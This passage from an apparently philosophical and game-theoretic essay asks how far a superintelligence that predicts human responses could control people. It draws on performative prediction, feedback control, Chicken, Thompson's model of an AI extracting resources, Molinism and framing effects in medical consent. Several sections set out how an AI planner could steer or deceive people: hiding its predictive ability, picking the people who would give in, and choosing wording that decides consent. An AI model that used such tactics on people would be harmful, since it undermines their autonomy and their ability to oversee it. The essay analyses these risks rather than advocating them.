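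Aaronson says he is sceptical of this picture himself. Radiation left over from the early universe might carry freebits, but it dates from some 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and a person deep in a mine would presumably lose this sort of freedom while they were there. Neuroscientists do not know how much of the randomness in neurons has a quantum origin. Aaronson says he would be proved wrong if outsiders could predict people as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator, because that would mean freebits play no part in human choices.

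One objection he takes particularly seriously involves a deterministic AI that settles close decisions by consulting motion sensors in a gerbil's box. The gerbil may make the AI harder to predict, but it would be odd to say it makes the AI free. This is a problem for a theory of freedom but matters much less for prediction, since a planner that can't predict Tom has the same difficulty whether the noise comes from deep in his character or from something like the gerbil.

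Freebits could also leave most of life predictable. Aaronson describes an imaginary machine that predicts what people will order for dinner and which socks they will pick, but regularly fails to predict the decisions that change their lives. The machine would still be very useful to a planner, who could try to get results through the small choices it does predict.

### Forecasts that their subject hears

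A person can also make a forecast wrong by learning what it is. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it was about. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, replied by showing that a public forecast can allow for its own effect. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the problem in machine learning, describes their reply.

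Suppose Ruth tells Tom the probability *p* that he will buy her bicycle. Tom dislikes people telling him what he will do, so he buys with probability 0.9 − 0.6*p*.

| Chance that Ruth announces | Chance that Tom then buys |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 100% | 30% |

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after Tom has heard it. Here that requires *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, so 1.6*p* = 0.9, and the only accurate forecast is *p* = 0.5625.

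Simon's general argument shows that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if the response to forecasts has no sudden jumps. On a square graph with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, the response is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge. Any such curve must touch the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

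Ruth could find it by trial and error if she had a series of buyers like Tom. She announces 90% and finds that 36% buy, so she announces 36% to the next group and finds that 68% buy. Announcing 68% gives 49%, and announcing 49% gives 61%. Each announcement is on the opposite side of 56.25% from the last and 0.6 times as far away. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general version of this result, in which repeatedly retraining a model leads to a stable one if people respond weakly enough to its predictions. If buyers like Tom responded strongly enough to push the 0.6 above 1, Ruth's errors would grow instead.

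No forecast announced to a strict contrarian can be self-consistent. Suppose Tom always buys when Ruth announces less than 50% and always refuses when she announces 50% or more. His probability of buying jumps from 100% to 0% and never equals the forecast. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) suggests that a person could defeat statistical forecasts as well, for instance by doing something 30% of the time when the forecast is 70%. But if he always reverses the odds this way, a forecast of 50% is correct, and he can defeat every forecast only if his response has a jump like Tom's.

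The same problem can arise with whole economies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

But none of this limits Ruth much if she cares more about selling the bicycle than about predicting correctly. She can choose her announcement for its effect, and the table shows how Tom responds to each one. If she tells him he will never buy the bicycle, she has a 90% chance of a sale. A strict contrarian is even easier to control when there are only two options, because Ruth can get the one she wants by predicting the other.

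Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) formalize a similar idea in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. In one of their examples, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases, while a forecast of few cases leads them to do nothing, and cases rise. Neither forecast is correct, but the forecaster can still say correctly how many cases there will be *if* officials impose distancing and how many if they don't. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision. Similarly, Ruth's table lists what Tom will do after each announcement, and it remains correct as long as he doesn't see it.

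### Keeping the forecast secret

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which have no effect on events. Ruth could seal a card reading "he will buy" in an envelope, tell Tom that he will never buy, and let him open the envelope after he has paid. Aaronson describes the same procedure and does not think the secrecy should comfort anyone. He expects that a predictor that could do this reliably would change people's view of themselves as much as one that told them its forecasts beforehand.

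To explain why secrecy makes such a difference, Ismael imagines a box with a red light and a green light that always flashes the opposite colour to the prediction it receives. Anyone who sees the prediction go in can tell which light will flash. Only the predictor whose own prediction goes into the box has a problem, because it has to predict its prediction before it can make it. She compares this to the sentence "This sentence is false."

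A planner may find it hard to act on a forecast without revealing it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him. The driver can tell from the refusal what the agent expects, and may prove him wrong by driving more carefully.

Scriven thought that keeping a prediction secret might not be enough to make a person predictable. Suppose a person wants above all to be unpredictable, knows everything the predictor knows about him, and can work out what follows from it before he has to choose. If that information implied that he would choose A, he would work this out and choose B. The information must therefore imply something false about his choice, or nothing at all. In Scriven's view, ordinary secrecy doesn't help because the prediction is "unmakable", so there is nothing to keep secret.

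David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in their 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven's argument assumes the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can both finish their calculations. But the more the avoider calculates, the more the predictor has to calculate to predict him, and vice versa, so there may be no amounts of calculation that are enough for both. If only the predictor finishes, its forecast is correct, but if only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess.

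The reply works against people facing a superintelligence, because they are unlikely to be the side that finishes its calculations. They would also have to know what the superintelligence knows about them. A person with a comparable machine might come closer to meeting Scriven's conditions.

Otherwise, Tom can toss a coin. Scriven recommends a randomising device to anyone who can't work out the forecast, and with *n* options it reduces the predictor's chance of success to 1 in *n*. Tom should use a real coin, because the choices people make when they try to be random are often predictable. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that looked for patterns as people tried to press two keys in an unpredictable order, and it guessed the next key about 70% of the time. But few people would want to choose a career or a husband at random.

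### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some announcements make the predicted action more likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which the new probability is a weighted average of the forecast and what the probability would otherwise have been. If Tom would otherwise have a 40% chance of buying and Ruth announces 80%, equal weights raise his chance to 60%. If all the weight were on her announcement, any probability she announced would be correct.

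When any of several forecasts would come true if given, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts a share price for people who trade on its predictions. The AI would influence the world by choosing one self-consistent price over another, and it might favour stable futures because they are the easiest to predict accurately.

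Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to get better at predicting people. A predictor can learn how they behave, or steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A video platform that promotes what it expects people to watch does some of both. The distinction matters for step 2 because a long record of correct forecasts about Tom might mean that the forecaster understands him, or only that it has left him few other options.

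### Winning without foreseeing the moves

William James described a form of control that needs no such record. In his 1884 lecture "The Dilemma of Determinism", he imagined an expert playing chess against a novice. The expert can't foresee which moves the novice will make, but he knows every possible move and has an answer to each that brings him closer to checkmate. James used the analogy to explain how God could guarantee where the world ends up while leaving people real choices along the way.

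The philosopher Peter Geach developed the picture in *Providence and Evil* (1977). His God is a grand master who plays against many people at once. Some of them help his plan and others try to ruin it. His replies depend on their moves, but the plan succeeds either way. Nobody can make him improvise, because he has already considered every line of play. This God does not need middle knowledge, which is knowledge of what each possible free creature would do in each possible situation.

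In a related chess example, Yudkowsky points out that anyone who could always predict Garry Kasparov's next move could play as well as Kasparov. A spectator who plays poorly may have no idea what Kasparov will do next, yet can be very confident that he will beat an amateur. James's expert instead doesn't know the weaker player's moves, but in both examples the result is easier to foresee than the moves because the stronger player can adjust to whatever happens.

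Engineers call this feedback control, which means reaching a goal by correcting after each step instead of forecasting every step. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast, though it does rely on the generalisation that the heater warms the room. A planner that works this way also needs some idea of how people will respond to its next action, but not of what they will do ten actions later.

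### What correction is worth

Suppose a plan has ten steps that must happen in order, and the planner forecasts each one correctly 90% of the time. If it has to choose all ten steps in advance, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. To succeed in 99 plans out of 100, it would need forecasts that were right 99.9% of the time. If it can see each miss and try again, it succeeds every time and takes about 11 attempts on average (10/0.9) to complete the ten steps.

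In practice, some failures cannot be repaired, for example because the person calls the police. If each attempt has probability *f* of failing this way, a step eventually succeeds with probability 0.9/(0.9 + *f*), and the whole plan succeeds with that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Attempts that fail beyond repair | Attempts that fail harmlessly | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
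| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 2% | 8% | 80% |
| 5% | 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 0% | 35% |

The planner predicts equally well in every row, but the rows differ in how much damage its mistakes do. A planner that was right only half the time, but failed beyond repair in 1% of attempts, would succeed in 82% of its plans. That is slightly better than the planner in the second row, though it would need about twenty attempts instead of eleven.

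Missing data, chaos and quantum randomness all make some of the planner's forecasts wrong. When the planner can try again, these errors delay it and make it watch people more closely. They protect people when an error would seriously set the planner back. Long plans are also more likely to fail. If each step has a 2% chance of failing, a plan that needs all fifty of its steps to work succeeds only about a third of the time. Even Knightian uncertainty, where no probabilities can be assigned to what a person will do, would not stop a planner that had a good response ready for each possibility. People may act differently once they hear a forecast about themselves, which limits what a planner can honestly tell them but would barely hinder a dishonest one.

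### Whether life is enough like chess

James's expert has advantages that no planner in society could count on. He can see the whole board, and he knows that the novice must move on his turn and has perhaps thirty legal moves. Outside chess, people can refuse to answer, leave town, ask a friend for advice, or do something nobody anticipated. A planner that doesn't know all the possible moves can't prepare a reply to each one.

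People also learn from failed attempts, but the calculation above treats each attempt as a fresh start. After one clumsy trick, Tom will probably look harder at the next. At 90% accuracy this may not matter very much, since the planner makes only about one mistake in the whole plan. The planner that is right half the time makes about ten, and its 82% figure depends on nobody becoming suspicious after the first few.

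Feedback control is most powerful over results that many people could bring about, because one person's refusal does little to prevent them. The expert can abandon one line of attack for another because any checkmate wins. Similarly, a planner that needs money can try another bank when the first refuses. If it needs one particular woman's signature and she will not sign, correction lets it try again, but it cannot turn to someone else.

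Under the argument's definitions, James's novice is still a player. The expert always wins, but he does not have the novice's response function and has to treat each of the novice's moves as a genuine reply. A superintelligence that got its way by correction alone could leave people just as powerless, but step 4 would give no reason to call them pieces.

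## When being predictable helps the weaker side

James's novice loses even though the expert cannot foresee his moves. Conversely, a planner can know exactly what someone will do and still do worse than that person. Who benefits from this knowledge depends on the game they are playing.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Tom and Ruth each lay down a penny showing heads or tails. Ruth takes both coins if they match, and Tom takes both if they don't. Suppose Tom shows heads 60% of the time and Ruth knows it. She shows heads every time, so she wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, which costs Tom an average of 0.2 pennies a round. If he tosses his penny to decide which side to show, she wins half the rounds on average whatever she does. He could tell her beforehand that he is doing this and still break even on average. But if Ruth can foresee how each toss will land, she matches every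 one and wins a penny a round.

Tom's strategy is the odds with which he chooses each side, and the draw is the side that comes up this time. A response function may consist only of odds, so a superintelligence could know Tom's response function perfectly and still have no advantage over him in this game, unless it could also predict individual draws.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a strategy that guarantees it at least a certain average result against any opponent. This strategy is often mixed, meaning that the player chooses at random with fixed odds. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that the best strategy to play in these games is also the best one to commit to openly, so a player who uses it gains nothing by keeping the odds secret.

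Many people don't play that well. A program that correctly guesses a person's next key 70% of the time, as Aaronson's did, would win an average of 0.4 pennies a round. Professionals seem to do better. The encyclopedia article *Matching pennies* reports that the choices of kickers and goalkeepers at football penalties resemble the mixture the theory recommends. But choosing in the right proportions doesn't help a player who reveals each choice in advance. The tennis player Andre Agassi has said that he could tell where Boris Becker would serve from where Becker put his tongue, and that the hard part was not letting Becker notice.

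### Gaining from a known strategy

In most dealings between people, both sides can gain or lose together, and then a person can benefit from the other side knowing their strategy. Conitzer uses the following game, shown here with Tom's payoff first and Ruth's second.

| | Ruth plays left | Ruth plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Tom plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Tom plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If Tom and Ruth choose at the same time, up is better for Tom whatever Ruth does. Ruth expects him to play it, so she plays left and each of them gets 1. Tom can do better by making a commitment to down, which means binding himself to it so that Ruth must adapt. She then plays right and he gets 2. This works only if the commitment is absolute and Ruth sees it. Just announcing "down" would not work, because Tom would gain by switching to up afterwards and Ruth knows it.

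Tom can do even better by committing to odds. If he plays up 49% of the time and down 51%, Ruth still prefers right, which gives her 0.51 on average instead of 0.49 for left. Tom then averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. If Ruth could foresee the draw, she would play left whenever he was about to play up, so he could do no better than play down every time and get 2. That is about half a point less than he gets when she knows only the odds, but still twice what he gets when she can't see his choice at all.

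The 2.49 is also fragile. Ruth prefers right by only 0.02, and if she carelessly plays left, Tom's average drops to 0.49. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that in almost all games, a best commitment to a single action holds up when the other side settles for slightly less than its best reply, but a best commitment that involves a mixture does not. Someone dealing with a planner whose reasoning they don't fully understand would be wise to commit to something simple.

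If a planner can predict Tom, he still has to bind himself, but he does not have to prove to the planner that he has done so.

### The paradox of omniscience

In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), the political scientist Steven Brams uses game theory to ask how an all-knowing being would fare against an ordinary person. One of his games is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Tom's rank first.

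| | Planner swerves | Planner drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Tom swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Tom drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the planner always foresees what Tom will do, and Tom knows this. He can reason as follows:

1. If I swerve, the planner will foresee it and choose between 3 and 4. It will drive straight, and I will get 2.
2. If I drive straight, the planner will foresee it and choose between 2 and 1. It will swerve, and I will get 4.
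3. So I should drive straight.

Tom gets his best outcome, while the planner gets its second worst. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience in the chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. Because the planner can foresee Tom's choice, Tom doesn't have to worry that it might drive straight too, as he would if neither driver could foresee the other's choice.

The planner has reduced the game to a decision problem, as step 3 describes, and picked the best action given Tom's response function. But that function is "straight, whatever you do", so the planner can get at most 2. The bicycle sale could go the same way. Suppose Tom has sworn never to pay more than $45 and really would walk away. If Ruth can predict this, she asks for $45, because a dealer would give her only $40. If she can't, she may well ask for $140 and lose the sale. Tom gets the bicycle for $45 because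 he is a piece by the argument's definition.

Knowledge hurts the planner here because it puts the planner in the position of moving second. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, apart from special cases with ties, if the best commitment is to a single action, that action and the other side's best reply already form an equilibrium. Chicken has two such equilibria, one in which Tom swerves and one in which the planner does. Committing first lets Tom choose which one they end up in.

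### How many games work this way

Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 possible tables of this size. Many are the same game with the rows, columns or players swapped, which leaves 78 distinct games. Brams finds that the paradox can occur in six of them, including Chicken. In all six, the person gets their best outcome and the all-knowing side gets something worse. In two more games, the result still ranks higher for the person than for the all-knowing side, but both would prefer another outcome that the all-knowing side's omniscience prevents them from reaching.

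Six in 78 is about 8%, but that is a poor guide to how often the paradox would arise in life, where some kinds of game are much more common than others. Brams describes his results as guides to thinking that have no empirical support. He also considers other powers, such as being able to outlast an opponent or make threats in repeated play. None of these powers is effective in 31 of the 57 games where the players disagree about the best outcome, so Chicken is not the only game in which being superior doesn't help.

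### Letting the planner move again

Brams proposes a way out of the paradox. The players make their first choices, then take turns to change them, each looking ahead to where the changes will lead. Suppose Tom drives straight and the planner swerves. The planner can then steer back into Tom's path. Tom must now choose between crashing, which he ranks 1, and swerving, which he ranks 2. He swerves, and the planner stops there because it has its best outcome. If Tom foresees this, driving straight no longer looks attractive. Both swerve at the start, each gets 3, and neither gains by changing course.

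The sequence passes through the crash and out again. That makes sense if the "crash" is a strike or an embargo, which hurts both sides for as long as it lasts, but drivers who crash on a road don't get another turn. In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jeff Jordan (2023) argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games", where each side chooses once. He concludes that omniscience is an asset in some games and a liability in others.

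Even where play continues, Brams's solution assumes that Tom can still change his mind. If he has thrown his steering wheel out of the window, the planner will crash if it steers back into his path, and it can foresee that too. Further moves therefore help the planner mainly against people who can still back out of their commitments, which is probably most people.

Foreseeing Tom's choice more perfectly wouldn't help the planner in Chicken, because once his choice is fixed, the planner has the same two options. It would help the planner to be able to change his choice before he makes it. Open Magazine's *Playing with God*, a review of Brams's later book *Divine Games*, overlooks this when it objects that Brams gets his results by weakening omniscience, and that no human could match a being that really foresaw everything. The reviewer also doubts that game theory applies at all, since it typically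 assumes that each player knows what the other knows, and so on without end. But the paradox only requires Tom to know that the planner will foresee his choice and that it would rather swerve than crash.

### A predictor that rewards a disposition

In Chicken, the planner gives way because a crash would be worse. A predictor might also choose to reward people for how it expects them to act, as in Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person can take only a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both.

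Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever the closed box contains. Yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with far more money. *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2009) points out that Nozick's puzzle requires highly accurate predictions, not perfect ones. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, people who take one box average *q* × $1,000,000, and people who take both average (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. People who take one box therefore average more when *q* exceeds 50.05%.

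Philosophers still disagree about what to do once the boxes are on the table. In a 2020 survey, 39% favoured taking both and 31% favoured taking one. But someone who thinks it rational to take both can agree that it would have been good to be a one-boxer when the predictor made its prediction. *Solving Newcomb’s problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, questions whether it is worth trying to become one in advance, since such a predictor is very unlikely to turn up and, if one did, it might just as well reward greed. A superintelligence would make predictors common, so their rarity would matter less. They might still reward greed, though, because the predictor decides which disposition to reward.

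### Withholding what the superintelligence wants

A superintelligence might also pay people because that was the cheapest way to get what it wanted. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, wants resources and is generally far stronger than people. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

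Thompson makes the people's position worse in stages. At first they can punish theft. Then they can't, but they can flee to a rival AI that takes less. Next they have nowhere to go, but the AI expects to deal with them for a long time. It can take everything now, gaining *S*, and then only a little each year, *s*, because people have lost their reason to produce. Or it can take a moderate tax, *T*, every year. If δ is how much it values next year's gains relative to this year's, it prefers the tax when

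δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With invented values of 100 for *S*, 40 for *T* and 10 for *s*, δ has to be at least two thirds. Thompson expects a machine that can back itself up to be that patient.

In his hardest case, the AI has a single opportunity to take from people. The people move first, because the AI can't take zinc they haven't produced yet. They choose between producing a surplus and producing only enough to live on. The table shows the AI's gains, again with invented numbers that follow Thompson's ranking. β is the value the AI puts on zinc it has to wait for, relative to zinc now.

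| What people produce | AI steals | AI trades | AI ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large surplus | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Only enough to live on | 10 | 60 × β | 30 |

If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is almost nothing to steal, so the AI either leaves them alone or pays in advance for zinc they will make later. It pays in advance only if β, which measures its patience, is at least 0.5 (60β ≥ 30). If the AI is less patient than that, people stay poor but keep what they have. Thompson adapted the idea from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

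Being predictable can help people here too, because paying in advance makes sense only if the AI expects them to do the work. Thompson's payoffs make that rather too easy to expect, because they don't count the labour people save by taking the money and producing nothing. If they did, some people would be tempted to cheat. An AI that could predict each person would know whom to trust, so it could give honest people credit that a less perceptive lender would refuse.

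His model is less convincing about the threat itself. It treats humanity as one agent, but the threat would depend on millions of people all refusing to produce a surplus. An AI that knew each person's response function could look for those who would give in for the least in return. The model's one-shot game also doesn't let the AI force anyone to work. Thompson discusses enslavement in his conclusion, arguing that a patient owner would keep its workers healthy because they would produce more. That may well limit cruelty, but it gives the workers no bargaining power.

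The largest difficulty is that the AI might not need human labour at all. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage: even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, its time might be worth more elsewhere. This shows that the AI can gain by trading with people who keep their land and energy, but not that trading is better for it than taking the land and energy and running its own machines on them. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might harm people as a side effect, and suggests that they could pay it to stop, but this would work only if they had something it wanted.

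### What the advantage requires

A person who gains from being predictable in a game like Chicken needs several things to be true at once:

- They can commit, so that they really would go through with it.
- They know that the planner can predict them.
- A standoff would hurt the planner.
- The planner has not committed first.
- The planner did not choose the game and can't easily leave it.

Tom has to show an ordinary driver his resolve, but a predictor would know whether he had it without being shown, so bluffing would be useless. Most people would swerve at the last moment, and the planner would know that. If the planner knows only the odds, Tom can make it swerve without being certain to drive straight. If we treat the ranks in Chicken as amounts and let *c* be the value of a crash to the planner, the planner does better by swerving when Tom's chance of driving straight is above 1/(3 −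 *c*).

| Value of a crash to the planner | Planner swerves if Tom's chance of driving straight is above |
|---|---|
| −100 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.9 | 91% |
| 2 or more | never swerves |

When a crash would be a disaster for the planner, even a slightly reckless Tom has a lot of power over it. Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* relies on this when it pits a space traveller against an alien that knows everything but can still die. A superintelligence with copies elsewhere might lose very little in most collisions with a single person, which would put it near the bottom of the table.

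It would also have reason to hide how well it can predict, as Agassi did. If Tom thinks the planner is an ordinary driver, he may swerve out of caution. People would presumably know that a superintelligence existed, but might not know it was behind a particular job offer or lawsuit.

Committing first may be easier for the planner than for Tom. It could hand the decision to a simple program that drives straight whatever Tom is predicted to do. It would also deal with millions of people, so a reputation for never giving way would be worth more to it than to any of them. To win this way, it has to ignore its own prediction of what Tom will do, so if he has already committed, they crash. But it could use its predictions beforehand to find the people who would back down.

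Individuals are probably weakest when the other side can choose whom to bargain with and when. If a second buyer is waiting behind Tom, his vow to pay no more than $45 gets him nothing. A superintelligence that saw his resolve could deal with someone else, unless it needed something only he could give and couldn't wait for his successor. It could also approach him before he had made up his mind.

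One person facing a superintelligence would rarely meet all these conditions at once. Organisations are more likely to. A government can bind itself by law, its officials may lose their jobs if they back down, and it may control something the AI can't get elsewhere. An electricity company with a fixed rule for cutting off a data centre benefits if the AI knows the company will follow it. Most of that benefit disappears once the AI has its own power station.

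## Influence by a mind that knows how each person would respond

Bargaining power matters most when a planner and a person want different things. But a superintelligence might mean well and want people to make up their own minds, and it is not obvious that it could let them. If it had everyone's response function, it would know before it spoke what each possible remark would lead them to do. Theologians have argued about a similar problem since the sixteenth century, because many of them believe in a God who knows what each person would do, uses that knowledge to govern the world, and still leaves people free.

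### Middle knowledge

The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina held that a free act has no cause that makes it inevitable, and that the person could have acted otherwise. To fit such acts into God's plans, he distinguished three stages in God's knowledge. Fischer (2009), in *More on Molinism*, explains that their order is logical and need not be an order in time:

1. God knows every necessary truth, including everything that each possible person could do.
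2. God knows what each possible person would freely do in every possible situation. This is middle knowledge.
3. God decides what to create, and therefore knows what will actually happen.

Middle knowledge is God's knowledge of how everyone who might ever exist would respond to any situation, held with certainty rather than as probabilities. God doesn't choose what it contains. Bergmann (2024), who defends the theory in *Modest Molinism*, compares it to a hand of cards that nobody in particular dealt.

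God can get a person to do something freely by arranging a situation in which they would choose to do it. In the Gospel of Luke, Jesus sends his disciples to fetch a donkey and tells them to say to the man who has it, "The Lord has need of it." A follower of Molina can say that Jesus knew the man would freely give up the animal if he heard those words. Foreseeing only that the man *will* give it up would be much less useful for planning, because God wouldn't learn from it what would have happened if the disciples had said something else.

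Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, applies the idea to rulers without divine powers. He writes that if you knew how each person would respond to every combination of incentives, you "would probably not need omnipotence to establish yourself as emperor of ...". This is step 3 of the argument about pieces, and Adams presents it as almost too obvious to need defending.

Even God could not obtain every free act by choosing the situation. If Tom would not freely betray his sister in any situation, nobody can get him to do it this way. Philosophers disagree about how much this limits God. Francisco Suárez, a Jesuit of Molina's time, thought it "incredible" that God could not obtain just about any free act he wanted. Alvin Plantinga, who revived the theory in the 1970s, argued that God might be unable to bring about the most desirable patterns of free action.

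A planner that can easily get each act it wants may still be unable to get all of them together without deception. Suppose Tom will go to a wedding only if he believes his sister is staying away, and she will go only if she believes the same of him. The planner can get either of them to go, but it can't get both to go without deceiving at least one.

An AI could choose from far fewer situations than God could, and it could not choose who exists, so there would be more acts it could not get people to do.

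### The manipulation objection

Several philosophers have objected that a God who governs like this manipulates people, and that manipulated people aren't free. In 2009 Dean Zimmerman developed the objection into a more elaborate argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Facts about what people would freely do could have come in any consistent combination.
2. In some combinations, a trivial difference in the world, such as the pattern of a few specks of dust before the Big Bang, goes with a difference in what somebody would freely do.
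3. In some of these, God could obtain any act open to any possible person through such trivial changes.
4. Nobody under another's complete control is free.
5. Molina's theory implies that people in that situation would be free, so the theory is false.

Bergmann disputes nearly all of this. He says a follower of Molina doesn't have to accept that every combination is possible. He admits this gains him little, because he does not claim to know that the troublesome combinations are impossible. Kvanvig, reviewing the collection *Molinism: The Contemporary Debate*, agrees that Molina's defenders can do without the general principle, but thinks they should say what narrower principle they rely on.

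Bergmann replies to the claim about dust that a circumstance is relevant to a free choice only if it is part of the person's mental state or can affect it. Dust from before the Big Bang meets neither condition, so God could not use it to steer anyone. He concedes that this doesn't answer the charge of manipulation, since God could have complete control through circumstances that do affect people's minds.

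The remaining claim is that nobody under complete control is free. Zimmerman says he is tempted to treat it as part of what "free" means, but adds, "I do not see how to prove this." He offers stories to make it plausible. Bergmann, following the philosopher Thomas Flint, answers that the stories shouldn't persuade anyone who is still undecided. Suppose it is true that Tom would buy the bicycle if Ruth offered him a ride. She offers, and he buys it. Bergmann would say that Tom was still able to refuse to buy it. If he had refused, it would have been false that he would buy it if Ruth offered him a ride. On this view, Tom has some power over the fact that Ruth relied on.

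Bergmann also argues that complete control over everyone is no worse for freedom than control over one act. If the man with the donkey acted freely, so would people whom God could get to do anything they could possibly do. Zimmerman accepts the comparison but concludes that neither the man nor the others would be free. The comparison can't settle whether they would be free, because each side uses it to extend a judgment it already held.

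According to Kvanvig, the underlying disagreement is about what makes an act free. Zimmerman holds that an act isn't free if another person controls it, even if that control isn't causal. William Lane Craig, another defender of Molina, requires only that the act be up to the person who does it. Most ordinary choices meet both conditions, so they give little guidance on which condition matters when only one is met.

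Finally, Bergmann objects to the word "manipulation", which usually suggests bad motives, harm and disrespect. He thinks parents are sometimes right to use a mild form of this control over their children, though they can take it too far. In his view, God may rightly go much further, because a creator has a different relationship to his creatures and a perfect being would never slip from respectful control into harmful manipulation. He adds that even theologians who deny middle knowledge must grant God far more of the insight into people that good parents and con artists have. Using that insight for our good would arguably be loving.

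The thesis *On Molinism and Manipulation* applies standard definitions of objectionable manipulation to such a God and concludes instead that he would be a manipulator. It also concludes that people would keep only the kind of freedom that is compatible with determinism.

### What carries over to an AI

Bergmann's two defences of God's right to control people do not work for an AI. The AI did not create Tom, so it has no creator's rights over him. (The example of parents suggests it is doubtful that creating something gives anyone a right to control it.) Nor can anyone assume that an AI is perfectly good. Someone would have to show that it is, and people judging its character by its behaviour would be judging a mind that knew how they would react to whatever it did.

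His reply about dust doesn't help people either. The wording of a question reaches the mind of the person who hears it, so it counts as relevant by his test even if it seems trivial. In the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues, an algorithm raised people's error rate just by changing the order of the symbols on a screen.

His defence of freedom does carry over to an AI, and is even easier to make there. Adams has two objections to middle knowledge, and neither applies to a planner that knows only odds. One is that nothing could make it true that a person would freely do something in a situation that never arises. The act never happens, so it can't make the claim true, and if the situation guaranteed the act, the act would not be free. But the claim that Tom has a 60% chance of buying can be true because of what he is like now, without guaranteeing that he will buy.

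The other objection concerns the order of explanation. In Molina's theory, God consults the truth about what Tom would do before deciding to create him, so that truth comes before Tom's existence and all his choices in the order of explanation. Adams thinks an act is free only if nothing earlier in that order rules out its alternative. Climenhaga and Rubio, in *Molinism: Explaining our Freedom Away*, also argue that nobody would be free if God chose what to create in the light of such truths. An AI, however, would have to learn about Tom from Tom himself, after he existed and partly from choices he had already made. A forecast of 60% also wouldn't rule out his buying or his refusing.

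So a person could be free, by a demanding standard, even when dealing with a machine that knew how he would respond to whatever it did. The machine could still wrong him, as a con artist wrongs his victim even though the victim usually hands over the money freely.

A planner could also control people while hardly ever interfering. The philosopher Bruce Langtry imagines a prison governor who can tell five minutes in advance when a prisoner will form the intention to leave. She keeps the doors unlocked except when she foresees an attempt. At almost any moment a prisoner who tried the door would find it unlocked, but no prisoner is free to leave. An AI that left people alone whenever it foresaw that they would do what it wanted could look just as permissive.

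### An adviser who knows the odds

Now suppose the planner is a hospital's AI adviser. Nadia is considering a knee operation, and the adviser wants her to decide for herself. It can describe the operation truthfully in three ways. The figures are invented.

| What the adviser tells Nadia | Chance that she consents |
|---|---|
| Of every 100 patients, 90 are free of pain a year later | 80% |
| Of every 100 patients, 90 are free of pain a year later and 10 are not | 65% |
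| Of every 100 patients, 10 are still in pain a year later | 50% |

The way a choice is worded can affect what people choose. In 1982, the physician Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that people choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer favoured surgery more often when they read the chance of surviving rather than the chance of dying, although the numbers were equivalent.

An ordinary doctor also has to choose a description, but she can honestly say that she doesn't know what difference it will make. The adviser does know, so whichever description it gives, it in effect sets the odds of consent. Picking one at random doesn't avoid this, because the chance of consent is then the average of the three, which is 65%, the same as for the middle one. Saying nothing, or leaving the matter to a doctor whose habits it knows, also has a predictable effect. The adviser's knowledge alone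 seems to prevent it from being neutral.

How much power this gives the adviser depends on whether the percentages, like the 60% in Ruth's table, describe a group or one person. Suppose they describe a hundred patients like Nadia, and that anyone who would consent after a less favourable description would also consent after a more favourable one. Then 50 patients consent and 20 refuse whatever the adviser says, and the wording decides the matter for only the other 30. Only an adviser that knew every patient individually could tell which 30 they were, and it would know, with each of them, that its wording would decide whether they consented.

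If the percentages instead describe Nadia herself, her decision could still go either way after each description. The adviser then shifts her odds by up to 30 points but doesn't determine her decision, which is still up to her.

### Whether the adviser manipulates

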